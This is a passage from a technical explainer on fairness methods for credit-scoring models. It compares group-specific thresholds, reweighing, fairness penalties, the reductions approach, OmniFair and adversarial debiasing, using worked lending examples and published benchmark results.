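However, the base model was the best of 1,000. On three of the five main datasets, it came from a method designed for fairness. Cruz and Hardt argue that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores, perhaps because some use more computing. A developer who follows their approach may therefore still train many models, but would choose one for accuracy and then adjust its thresholds for fairness. The experiment doesn't show how well the first decent model would have done.

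They tested only tabular data, where gradient-boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities. Results might differ for images and text. They also left out German Credit, partly because its coding makes it impossible to recover applicants' sex accurately. That coding problem casts doubt on the 0.4-point figure for women and men in that dataset.

### When the scores have lost information

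Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which post-processing fails badly. Half of all people repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and a single other feature matches it for 90%, with independent errors. (The percentages are one instance of a general formula.) A classifier trained only to make correct yes-or-no decisions will use group alone, because that is right 95% of the time. Post-processing then has no information about people except their group, so it can equalize the odds only by treating everyone the same, which gives 50% accuracy. A classifier that used only the other feature would have met equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

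Keeping the probabilities prevents this particular failure. In the same example, they are:

| | Other feature favourable | Other feature unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Group more likely to repay | 0.994 | 0.679 |
| Group less likely to repay | 0.321 | 0.006 |

A single threshold of 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second, but thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second approve exactly the people with the favourable feature. These scores distinguish between people in the same group, while the decisions at 0.5 do not, so a lender adjusting a finished model should work from its scores rather than its decisions.

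In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, scores don't help either. If the developer limits the model to one feature, training will select group membership, and the scores won't reflect the other feature. Few lenders would put race into a model, but a close proxy could have a similar effect in a very small one. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers have to consider fairness during training and can correct any remaining unfairness afterwards. Cruz and Hardt, who trained much more flexible models, found no sign of these counterexamples in their data.

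Scores can also be wrong for one group. The usual requirement is calibration within each group, which means, for example, that 70% of people in group B with a score of 0.7 repay. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) shows that with calibrated scores, the method finds the best fair classifier possible from that score and group membership. Suppose the group B applicant with a score of 0.45 in the worked case really had a 0.55 probability of repaying. Approving them would then raise expected accuracy by 1 point and halve the gap. A lender should check for errors like this before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

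A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If most people in group B have thin credit files and the model gives them all a score of 0.45, that score may be perfectly calibrated but not distinguish those who would repay from those who wouldn't. Any threshold approves or denies all of them together. Telling them apart requires a new feature or a better model, so the developer has to go back to training.

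### The people who change sides

Group thresholds change decisions for people near the threshold, and can affect one group more than another. On German Credit, removing the gap changed the decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Dai and colleagues explain that women were the smaller group, so each changed decision moved their selection rate further than it would have moved men's. Women were also closer to the threshold on average. Many of these changes are approvals, which women may welcome, but the decision now depends on exactly where the lender sets the threshold for more women than men.

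Whether the changes correct an injustice depends on why the scores differ. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations in which the scores, groups and outcomes can have exactly the same statistical pattern, so the method would change exactly the same decisions in both. In one, the score relies on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language someone speaks at home, and the changes would undo profiling. In the other, the score relies on wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays, and the changes would treat equally wealthy people differently because of their group.

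Equalising selection rates can widen the gap between groups in the share of approved applicants who are likely to repay. In the worked case, this share was 75% in group A and 70% in group B under the original threshold. After the lender equalised selection rates at 60%, the shares were 80% and 62%. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) study the requirement that the share likely to repay be equal across groups, both among approved applicants and among rejected ones. They show that thresholds generally violate this requirement even when the scores are the true probabilities, and give a method for finding the best classifier that meets it, which involves some randomisation.

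A lender may want to satisfy several criteria at once. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, randomise between group thresholds to make selection rates, error rates and repayment among approved applicants approximately equal across groups, while changing as few decisions as possible. Exact equality on all three is usually impossible. They report a small loss of accuracy on an income dataset and on COMPAS.

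A lender also has to recalculate its thresholds whenever it changes its overall approval rate, as Xian and Zhao (2024) note in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. Suppose the lender in the worked case approves 80% of each group with thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. If it becomes more cautious and raises both thresholds by 0.1, it will approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

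*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adjusts the scores themselves by mapping every group's scores onto one shared distribution. Applying any single threshold to the new scores then selects the same share of each group for approval. Xian and Zhao caution that such methods may not give the highest accuracy at each threshold, and they regard finding scores that do as an open problem.

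### Thresholds that don't use group membership

All these methods require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding. Lenders often don't have this information, and Regulation B wouldn't let them set a separate credit-score threshold for each race. Several researchers have therefore worked out the best rule for a lender that knows the groups of people in its development data but not those of new applicants.

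Xian and Zhao replace the group thresholds with one for each applicant. A second model estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, and their threshold is the average of the group thresholds, weighted by those probabilities. If the thresholds are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, an applicant with a 75% chance of belonging to group A faces a threshold of 0.55. The lender has to calculate the two group thresholds specifically for this method, because averaging moves applicants' thresholds towards the middle.

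Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach the same kind of rule by a different route. They give each decision a bias score:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\text{expected reduction in the gap if the decision changes}}{\text{expected loss of accuracy if the decision changes}} .$$

The denominator is |2*p* − 1|, as before. The numerator depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. For an approved applicant, it is

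$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{features})}{P(A)} - \frac{P(B \mid \text{features})}{P(B)},$$

where group A is the one with the higher selection rate. For a denied applicant the sign is reversed. The lender changes the decisions with the highest bias scores until the gap is small enough. This is the knapsack method again, except that the lender is now unsure how much each change is worth.

The next table applies both rules to four invented applicants from groups of equal size. Changing every decision with a bias score above 10 gives the same result as averaging thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4.

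| Probability of repayment | Probability of being in group A | Original decision | Bias score | Personal threshold | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80% | Approve | 6 | 0.56 | Approve |
| 0.55 | 60% | Approve | 4 | 0.52 | Approve |
| 0.45 | 10% | Deny | 16 | 0.42 | Approve |
| 0.30 | 10% | Deny | 4 | 0.42 | Deny |

The method works only as well as the features predict the protected attribute. If the second model is certain about everyone's group, the rule is the same as using ordinary group thresholds. If the features don't predict group membership at all, every bias score is zero and the lender can't tell which changes would help. The method can also misjudge individuals, because a member of group B whose features resemble those of group A faces a higher threshold, even though the adjustment is meant to help group B.

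For equalized odds, the second model must predict group and outcome together, and each decision gets two bias scores instead of one. Chen and colleagues found that tightening the limit could then reverse earlier changes. In simulated data, some decisions that changed under a 15-point limit changed back under a 1-point limit.

They tested the method on photographs of celebrities, where the models predicted labels such as "big nose". The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the difference between groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

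| Label and protected attribute | No limit | 5-point limit | 1-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose, sex | 84.1% (44.9) | 83.3% (4.3) | 83.2% (1.7) |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 85.2% (19.0) | 84.7% (5.6) | 83.1% (1.7) |
| Attractive, age | 82.0% (24.7) | 78.2% (6.6) | 76.9% (2.0) |

On the first task, accuracy fell by less than a point while a very large gap almost disappeared. On the third, accuracy fell by five points. The test gaps often exceeded the limits because Chen and colleagues set the rule on validation data. The results still suggest that post-processing can work on images, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test.

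The method did poorly on COMPAS. Accuracy fell sharply as the gap between groups narrowed, and a method that used people's race at decision time did better. The version of the dataset used has only 5,278 cases, too few to estimate both the outcome and the protected attribute reliably. A small lender could also have too little data.

Xian and Zhao show that the rule meets its fairness limit if the group model's predicted chances match the actual share of each group among applicants with the same repayment score and the same prediction. For example, among applicants with the same score and a predicted 30% chance of belonging to group A, 30% should really belong to it. The model doesn't need to identify anyone's group with confidence. The resulting rule may not be the most accurate one that meets the limit, and errors in the group model can reduce accuracy more as the limit gets tighter.

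In their experiments on census, reoffending and biography data, methods that built fairness into training were sometimes more accurate than post-processing, but in most cases they couldn't reduce inequality as much. Post-processing was usually fairer when it could use group membership at decision time. Cruz and Hardt's clear result in favour of thresholds therefore may not apply to a lender that can't use race.

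Later work extends the theory to more criteria and more groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the most accurate classifier within a given fairness limit and develops ways to reach it by changing the data, the training or the finished model. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers several protected attributes, such as race and sex together, and limits on either the difference or the ratio between groups. The best rule still gives each person a threshold, which depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) allows more than two possible outcomes, and its solution reduces to thresholds when there are only two.

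Post-processing can also help an organisation that buys a model and can't retrain it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for a vendor's system that warns colleges about students at risk. One of its methods compares each prediction with the one the student would get if a protected attribute were different. This method ran separately for age, gender and residency status, producing three adjusted predictions for each student. A college can act on only one of them, and a correction for gender may widen the gap by age, so the college would need a method that handles all three attributes together.

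## Building fairness into the training data or the training objective

Adjusting thresholds changes a model's decisions but not its scores. A developer can also try to improve the scores, either by changing how much each past borrower counts in training or by having the training algorithm minimise error and disparity together. The finished model can then apply one rule to everyone, so a lender doesn't need to know an applicant's race to use it. The developer still needs actual or estimated race data during training, and many lenders keep that data from their modellers.

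In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) describe their method as "a systematic approach". It has a definite rule for choosing which model to train next but, like most competing methods, still trains many models.

### Reweighing

The simplest method changes only the training data. Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, gives each past borrower a weight that makes group membership and repayment statistically independent in the weighted data. For someone in group *a* with outcome *y*, the weight is

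$$W(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)} .$$

The top of the fraction is the share of borrowers who would have that group and outcome if repayment had nothing to do with group. The bottom is the share who actually do. In the first example, 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay, which gives these weights:

| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
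|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, defaulted | 40 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, defaulted | 60 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | 50 |

Wrongly denying a repayer in group B now counts 1.5 times as much during training as wrongly denying one in group A, which pushes the model toward fewer false denials in group B. The developer calculates the weights once and trains one model.

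Reweighing doesn't balance the features, though. Suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant has a long credit history:

| | Long history, repaid | Long history, defaulted | Short history, repaid | Short history, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| Group B | 16 | 6 | 24 | 54 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with a long history. It is right 80% of the time, and it approves 58% of group A and 22% of group B, a gap of 36 points. After reweighing, repayers still outweigh defaulters by 65 to 10 among people with long histories, and defaulters outweigh repayers by 90 to 35 among the rest. Training therefore produces the same rule, with the same gap.

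Agarwal and colleagues also found that reweighing produced good combinations of error and fairness but often left a substantial gap. In the FinRegLab evaluation, reweighting with four distinct weights changed almost nothing. The formula gives at most four distinct weights when there are two groups and two outcomes.

### A limit or a price on the gap

A developer can instead put the gap into the training objective. One way is to set a limit ε:

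$$\min_h \ \text{error}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(h) \le \varepsilon .$$

The other is to add a penalty with a weight λ:

$$\min_h \ \text{error}(h) + \lambda \times \text{gap}(h) .$$

The weight λ sets how much accuracy can be traded for a smaller gap. With λ = 0.5, a model that makes one more mistake per 100 applicants scores better in training if it narrows the gap by more than 2 points. A limit is easier to explain to an examiner, but a penalty is easier to use with most training algorithms. With a penalty, however, the developer doesn't know in advance which λ will produce which gap, and usually has to train a model at each of several values.

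Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, show that a penalty on the selection-rate gap amounts to another set of weights on past borrowers. If group B has the lower selection rate, and there are *N* borrowers in all, the weights are:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 − λ*N*/*N*<sub>A</sub> | 1 + λ*N*/*N*<sub>A</sub> |
| Group B | 1 + λ*N*/*N*<sub>B</sub> | 1 − λ*N*/*N*<sub>B</sub> |

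With 100 people in each group and λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2 for group A and 1.2 and 0.8 for group B. These are proportional to the reweighing weights, so in this example reweighing is the penalty method with λ fixed at 0.1. A developer who uses penalties can raise λ further if the gap is still too wide.

In the credit-history example, raising λ has no effect until about 0.83. Beyond that point, the best rule flips to approving people with *short* histories, and the gap is 36 points in the other direction, because these weights reward approvals in group B without limit. (Once λ passes 0.5, some weights fall below zero, and training treats a defaulter in group B as someone to approve.) A lender that knows one yes-or-no fact has only four rules to choose from, and none has a gap between 0 and 36 points. Models with more features allow many more rules, so the gap usually changes in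 smaller steps.

### The reductions approach

The lender can still reach a gap of 18 points by choosing at random between the long-history rule and approving everyone, using each half the time. The expected accuracy is then 65%. The only single rules that meet an 18-point limit are approving everyone and approving no one, and both are 50% accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues build this kind of randomisation into their method. They treat training as a game between a learner, which picks a classifier to keep its total cost low, and an opponent, which sets the penalty weights to make broken fairness limits expensive. For selection rates, the limits require each group's rate to be close to the overall rate. The game runs as follows:

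1. Start with equal weights on a group's selection rate being too high and on its being too low. These cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one.
2. Turn the weights into a cost of approving and a cost of denying each past borrower, and train a model that minimises the total cost.
3. Measure how far the model exceeds each limit on the training data, and increase the weights on the limits it broke. The sum of the weights can't exceed a cap *L*.
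4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Stop when neither side could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average play so far.

Denying someone costs 1 if they repaid and 0 if they defaulted. The cost of approving someone in group *a* is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{defaulted}] + \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'} ,$$

where *p*ₐ is the group's share of the data and λₐ is positive if the group's selection rate has been too high. With two groups of equal size, λ = 0.05 for group A and λ = −0.05 for group B, each approval costs 0.1 more than usual in group A and 0.1 less in group B.

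The result is the whole collection of models. For each applicant, the lender draws one of them at random and follows its decision. The method works with any training algorithm that accepts weighted examples. It gets its name from reducing fair classification to a series of ordinary weighted classification problems.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their classifier's error is at most 2ν plus sampling error above the lowest error of any classifier that meets the limits. They also prove that it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/*L* plus sampling error. The sampling error for a limit typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group a quarter as large as another has about twice the sampling error.

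The lowest error here means the lowest achievable by choosing a model, or drawing models at random, from a given family, such as logistic regressions on the lender's current features. The proof also assumes that every training run finds the model in that family that minimizes its objective, but ordinary training algorithms only approximate this minimum.

For selection rates and *k* groups, the game ends after at most 16*L*² ln(2*k* + 1)/ν² rounds, each of which trains at least one model. A developer could set *L* = 20 and ν = 0.01 to keep the optimisation errors to about 5 points on the limits and 2 points on accuracy. With two groups, the bound is then about 100 million rounds. Real runs are far shorter, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

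According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on fairness methods, the difference between two groups can be twice the limit the developer enters, because the method compares each group with the average. A developer who wants a gap of at most 4 points would therefore enter 2.

Random decisions can also give two identical applicants different answers. *FIFA* (2022) notes that the lender also has to store every intermediate model to make a prediction. For both reasons, a developer may prefer Agarwal and colleagues' second version, which trains one model at each point on a grid of penalty weights and lets the developer pick one. This version loses some of the benefit of mixing, but in their tests it performed almost as well on new data.

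The size of the grid depends on the number of groups and the fairness measure. With ten values for each weight that can vary freely, the number of models is:

| | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 10 | 1,000 |
| Equalized odds | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Agarwal and colleagues considered the grid too expensive for four groups.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* tested logistic regression and boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS, law-school records and a Dutch census. Most methods removed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. The reductions approach generally matched or beat reweighing, separate thresholds for each group, and relabelling, which changes recorded outcomes near the decision boundary and retrains the model. But every model had group membership as a feature, so the tests don't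 show how well the method works for a lender that can't use that information. Cruz and Hardt's larger comparison also allowed the use of group membership, and it found that one accurate model with adjusted thresholds did as well as any other method.

### Adversarial debiasing

In adversarial debiasing, the main model predicts repayment, and a second model, the adversary, takes the main model's score and predicts the applicant's group. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the main model to minimise

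$$\text{prediction error} - \alpha \times \text{adversary's error} .$$

The main model does well on this objective if its scores predict repayment but reveal little about the borrower's group. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the actual outcome, so it detects only group differences among repayers or among defaulters. The developer has to choose α, as with λ. A weak adversary can also miss a difference that a stronger one would find.

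### Shortening the sweep over λ

OmniFair, the system Zhang and colleagues built, reduces the number of values of λ a developer has to try. It relies on the fact that a higher price never makes the gap worse for the disadvantaged group. Let *s* be group B's selection rate minus group A's, and take the best models at two prices, λ₁ < λ₂. Each model is the best at its own price, so

$$\text{acc}_1+\lambda_1 s_1 \ge \text{acc}_2+\lambda_1 s_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{acc}_2+\lambda_2 s_2 \ge \text{acc}_1+\lambda_2 s_1 .$$

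Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(*s*₂ − *s*₁) ≥ 0, so *s* can't fall as λ rises. The first inequality then shows that accuracy can't rise. The best choice is therefore the smallest λ that meets the limit, and OmniFair finds it in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary model, with λ = 0, and stop if its gap is within the limit.
2. Try λ = 1 and keep doubling it until the gap is small enough.
3. Repeatedly train a model at the midpoint of the remaining range and discard half of the range, until less than 0.0001 is left.

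If the answer lies between 0 and 1, this takes 16 models. A grid with the same spacing would take about 10,000.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) removes the need for doubling when the classifier can use group membership and the measure is the selection-rate gap. In that case, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population.

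The proof holds only on the training data and only if training finds the best model for each penalty weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy and the gap on validation data. When they made the COMPAS validation set too small, the chosen model's gap exceeded the 3-point limit on test data.

Some fairness measures require training many more models. For example, when the developer wants the share of approved applicants who default to be equal across groups, the weights depend on the model's own decisions, so OmniFair has to raise λ in tiny steps, using each model to estimate the weights for the next. With a step of 0.001, reaching λ = 0.5 takes 500 models.

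Zhang and colleagues compared the methods under a 3-point limit on the selection-rate gap. The table shows how much test accuracy random forests lost, averaged over ten random splits.

| | OmniFair | Reweighing | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.8 points | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Adult (income) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Law school (bar exam) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Bank (marketing) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

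The methods differed by less than a point except on the law-school data. Even there, the losses with logistic regression were only 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the large losses came from combining those methods with random forests.

OmniFair took about 29 seconds to train a fair logistic regression on the Adult dataset, or 16 seconds when each training run started from the previous model. OmniFair was about ten times faster than the reductions approach. If OmniFair trained around 16 models, the reductions approach may have trained a few hundred, far fewer than its worst-case bound.

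A developer can also set several limits at once. OmniFair adjusts the λ for whichever limit the current model exceeds most, then repeats. On COMPAS, with 3-point limits on the gaps in selection rates and false negative rates, it found a solution in 7 seconds that a 96-second grid search missed. On test data, the selection rate gap fell from 23 points to 3 and the false negative rate gap from 18 to 4, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.6%. However, the process may never converge, because narrowing one gap can widen the other again.

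### Training once for every trade-off

A developer who doesn't yet know how much accuracy the business will give up needs models at many values of λ, the weight on the fairness penalty. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) train a single neural network to cover them all. They give the network λ as an extra input and vary it randomly during training, so the network learns to minimise the penalised error for every value. The developer can then set λ to any value and get the corresponding classifier without more training.

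They compared this with methods that need a separate run for each of 40 trade-offs. The data covered income, reoffending, photographs of celebrities and online comments. They calculated a confidence interval for the smallest gap achievable at each level of accuracy, and counted how often each method's gap was above that interval.

| Method | Results clearly worse than achievable | Approximate training time |
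|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 45% | 40 runs of 100 minutes |
| Reductions | 21% | 40 runs of 90 minutes |
| Penalty on average scores | 14% | 40 runs of 100 minutes |
| Penalty, one network for each λ | 2% | 40 runs of 100 minutes |
| Single network for all λ | 0% | 1 run of 105 minutes |
| Post-processing | 35% | 95 minutes, then 40 adjustments of 10 minutes |

Training 40 networks took about 67 hours, compared with less than two for the single network. The single network's perfect score is unsurprising, since Taufiq and colleagues built the intervals from that network. The 2% for separately trained networks is better evidence, because it means the single network lost little by learning all the trade-offs together. The post-processing result compares poorly with Cruz and Hardt's, but it comes from one method applied to neural networks.

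The intervals require data held out of training. With 1,000 such cases, the simplest formula Taufiq and colleagues use puts the network's accuracy within 4.3 points of the measured value at 95% confidence, and with 10,000 cases within 1.4 points. The lower end of the interval also depends on how close the network comes to the best achievable trade-off. This is unknown, so they estimate it by training two ordinary networks at random values of λ and checking whether either does better. This check changed 2 of their 12 curves.

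In *You Only Debias Once*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) train two sets of network parameters, one for accuracy and the other for both accuracy and fairness. Any weighted average of the two is also a usable model, so a developer can gradually adjust the balance between accuracy and fairness. On four tabular datasets, training took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary fair network and used twice the memory. On a census employment task, training took 4.25 seconds, while training 100 separate networks would have taken about 350 seconds. The trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were mostly as good as those of separately trained networks.

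Both methods require models that learn by small, continuous adjustments, as neural networks do. A lender that uses boosted trees, which learn by adding whole trees, can't apply either method directly.

### How many models each method trains

The next table gives the number of training runs for one fairness level and for a curve of 40 levels. The OmniFair numbers apply when fairness is measured by selection rates and λ is below 1.

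| Method | One level | Forty levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 1 | 40, by scaling the weights up or down |
| Penalty | 1 if the developer knows the right λ | 40 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 1 pair of models | 40 pairs |
| Reductions, repeated game | At least 1 per round | At least 40 × the number of rounds |
| Reductions, grid, two groups, selection rates | 10 or more | 40 |
| OmniFair | 16 | About 560 at most |
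| Single network for all λ | 1, plus 2 to check it | The same 3 |

The counts leave out ordinary hyperparameters, such as the depth of the trees. A developer who tries 25 settings of these at each of 40 values of λ trains 1,000 models. If the developer then keeps the model with the smallest measured gap, part of that model's advantage will again be luck.

Sweeping λ still differs from retraining at random, because raising λ shifts the average gap. With OmniFair, each result also rules out half of the remaining values of λ, so the developer can stop when the range is narrow enough, without guessing what another model might have achieved.

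### When the penalty misses the real gap

Most training algorithms improve a model in small steps, but a selection rate changes only when somebody's score crosses the threshold. Developers therefore often penalise a smoother stand-in, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a model can satisfy the stand-in perfectly and still be very unfair.

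Suppose four of five applicants in group A score 0.6 and the fifth scores 0.1, while four of five in group B score 0.45 and the fifth scores 0.7. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Adding the same amount to every score could change many decisions while leaving the penalty at zero.

Flexible models make this worse because they can equalise the averages by moving a few people's scores a long way, which changes few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible model on 1,000 people from the Adult data and found that tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the real gap unless they forced the model to be simple. They also examined a method that combines an upper and a lower bound on the gap to get a guarantee. For useful limits, often no model could satisfy both bounds.

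Their own method, SearchFair, keeps a smooth penalty but doesn't use it to measure fairness. It varies λ from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other to find where the real gap disappears. They prove that under certain conditions the real gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere between those extremes. The conditions rule out cases like the credit-history example, where many applicants share the same score.

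Han and colleagues' method penalises the difference in average scores. A developer who uses it should measure the gap in decisions at the actual threshold before choosing a trade-off.

### When a proxy replaces group membership

A model that can't use group membership can narrow the gap between groups only through features that correlate with membership. Its decisions can then depend on facts that have nothing to do with repayment. In the next example, 70% of people with a steady income repay and 40% of people without one do, wherever they live. Group B lives mostly in the north of the city and group A mostly in the south.

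| | Group A | Group B | Ordinary model | Penalised model (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, north | 12 | 18 | Approve | Approve |
| Steady income, south | 48 | 12 | Approve | Approve |
| No steady income, north | 8 | 42 | Deny | Approve |
| No steady income, south | 32 | 28 | Deny | Deny |

The ordinary model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The penalised model approves 68% and 72%, which cuts the gap from 30 points to 4, now in group B's favour. But it rejects 28 people in group B because they live in the south, and approves 8 people in group A who are no more likely to repay.

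Expected accuracy also falls by 5 points, from 64.5% to 59.5%. A lender that could use group membership would get a 4-point gap by approving 26 randomly chosen people in group B without steady income, and would lose only 2.6 points of accuracy. The penalised model has to approve 50 people, some of them outside group B, to have a similar effect. It needs fewer extra approvals when the features predict group membership better, but it is then in effect treating people differently by group.

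A related approach is to train models to hide demographic information altogether. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing this information can create new bias.

### Recent benchmarks and credit studies

Researchers haven't found a method that works best in every case. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) compared methods across many datasets and random seeds. Adversarial debiasing, the grid version of the reductions approach, and a method that re-encodes the features before training tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably. Adversarial debiasing also often lost a lot of predictive performance in exchange for fairness. Every method's results depended partly on how well the other features predicted the protected attribute.

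In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) tested 18 variants of fair classification methods and found that those that change the data or the training often missed their fairness target when the training data contained errors. Post-processing was less affected by these errors and was usually the fastest, but it gave less control over the trade-off. The benefit of changing the data also depended noticeably on the type of model trained afterwards.

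More tuning doesn't always help. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on artificial data generated with privacy protection. Several methods, especially those that change training, brought only modest, inconsistent improvements. Trying 25 hyperparameter combinations for each method changed the trade-off only slightly.

Many methods are also limited to two outcomes and two groups, as *FairSplit* (2026) notes. They can handle a decision to approve or deny a loan, but they can't compare several racial groups at once.

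The same model can score differently on fairness and accuracy depending on its decision threshold. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, an ordinary model on Adult had a selection-rate gap of 24 points and an accuracy of 84% with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of about 0.22, tuned on validation data, the gap was 40 points and accuracy was 78%, but a fairness measure based on error rates improved from 39 points to 28. A comparison that fixes every model's threshold at 0.5 may therefore rank methods differently from one that tunes each threshold.

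On some credit datasets, fairness looks easier to achieve than it is. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) reports that fairness methods improved on ordinary models. But on one of its datasets, a naive Bayes model with no fairness method had a selection-rate gap between men and women of only 0.2 points. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on repayers and on defaulters, was 50.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

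Combining methods can help. *The more the merrier* (2025), also on credit scoring, paired adversarial debiasing with recalibrating the finished scores. It found that a lender could improve a measure of equalized odds by nearly a third while losing less than 2% of accuracy.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested reweighing and adversarial debiasing on 20,000 applications to one digital lender in southern Europe. About 15% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. The protected group was a marginalised subgroup that Alcarva defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position.

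| | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Neither ordinary model used sensitive attributes, and the more accurate one had the larger disparity. Reweighing raised the ratio by at least 18 points and lowered AUC by 1.1 points, a much better result than in the FinRegLab evaluation. Alcarva's result comes from a single lender, so another lender would have to do one extra training run, with reweighing, on its own data to find out whether its result is closer to Alcarva's or FinRegLab's.

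## Computing the fairest possible model, or showing that none is fairer

If a lender trains many models, or raises the fairness penalty step by step, and finds no fairer model that it can accept, one may still exist. Even the stopping certificate that Hays and colleagues propose covers only further draws from one training recipe. To prove that no fairer model exists, a developer has to define a class of models and reach a conclusion about all of them, including those nobody has trained.

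### How small the gap can get on paper

The largest possible class contains every way of approving or denying the people in a dataset. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* determines which combinations of performance and selection-rate gap are possible in this class. It measures performance as utility, which is the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ reflects how harmful false approvals are.

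Take the earlier groups of 100 applicants, with 60 repayers in group A and 40 in group B, and let λ = 1. A perfect model has a utility of 1 and a gap of 20 points. The cheapest ways to narrow the gap are to deny repayers in group A or approve defaulters in group B. Each such change costs 0.01 of utility and narrows the gap by 1 point, so closing it takes 20 changes and leaves a utility of 0.8. In general, the highest utility with no gap is

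$$U^* = 1-\min\left[\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda\, n_B}{n_-}\right](r_A-r_B).$$

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the repayment rates, where group A has the higher rate. If the lender can randomise some decisions, a zero-gap alternative with at least the same utility exists exactly when the current model's utility is at most *U*\*.

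In this example, a utility of 0.8 means 90% accuracy. Model 1 was only 80% accurate, so the different repayment rates can't explain its gap. A lender that insisted on 95% accuracy could reduce the gap to 10 points but no further. (That figure follows from the paper's proof, but the printed formula for this case appears to contain a mistake.) Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that few real models are accurate enough for a firm to defend its gap by saying that fairness and accuracy must conflict.

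### Why such a model may be out of reach

To place those 20 changes correctly, a lender would have to know who will repay, but it can only distinguish between people whose recorded features differ. In the credit-history example from the previous section, the groups had these same repayment rates, so a lender that knew who would repay could have applied a rule with no gap and 90% accuracy. The lender in that example knew only one fact about each applicant, and every rule it could apply without a gap was 50% accurate.

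Even if the lender knew the true probability of repayment for every combination of features, and how common each combination was in each group, it would still have to choose which combinations to approve. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* proves that finding a fairer choice with at least the same utility is NP-complete. The knapsack method for group thresholds avoids this difficulty because every change within a group narrows the gap by the same amount. Here the amount varies, because approving one combination can add 6 people from one group and approving another can add 10 from the other.

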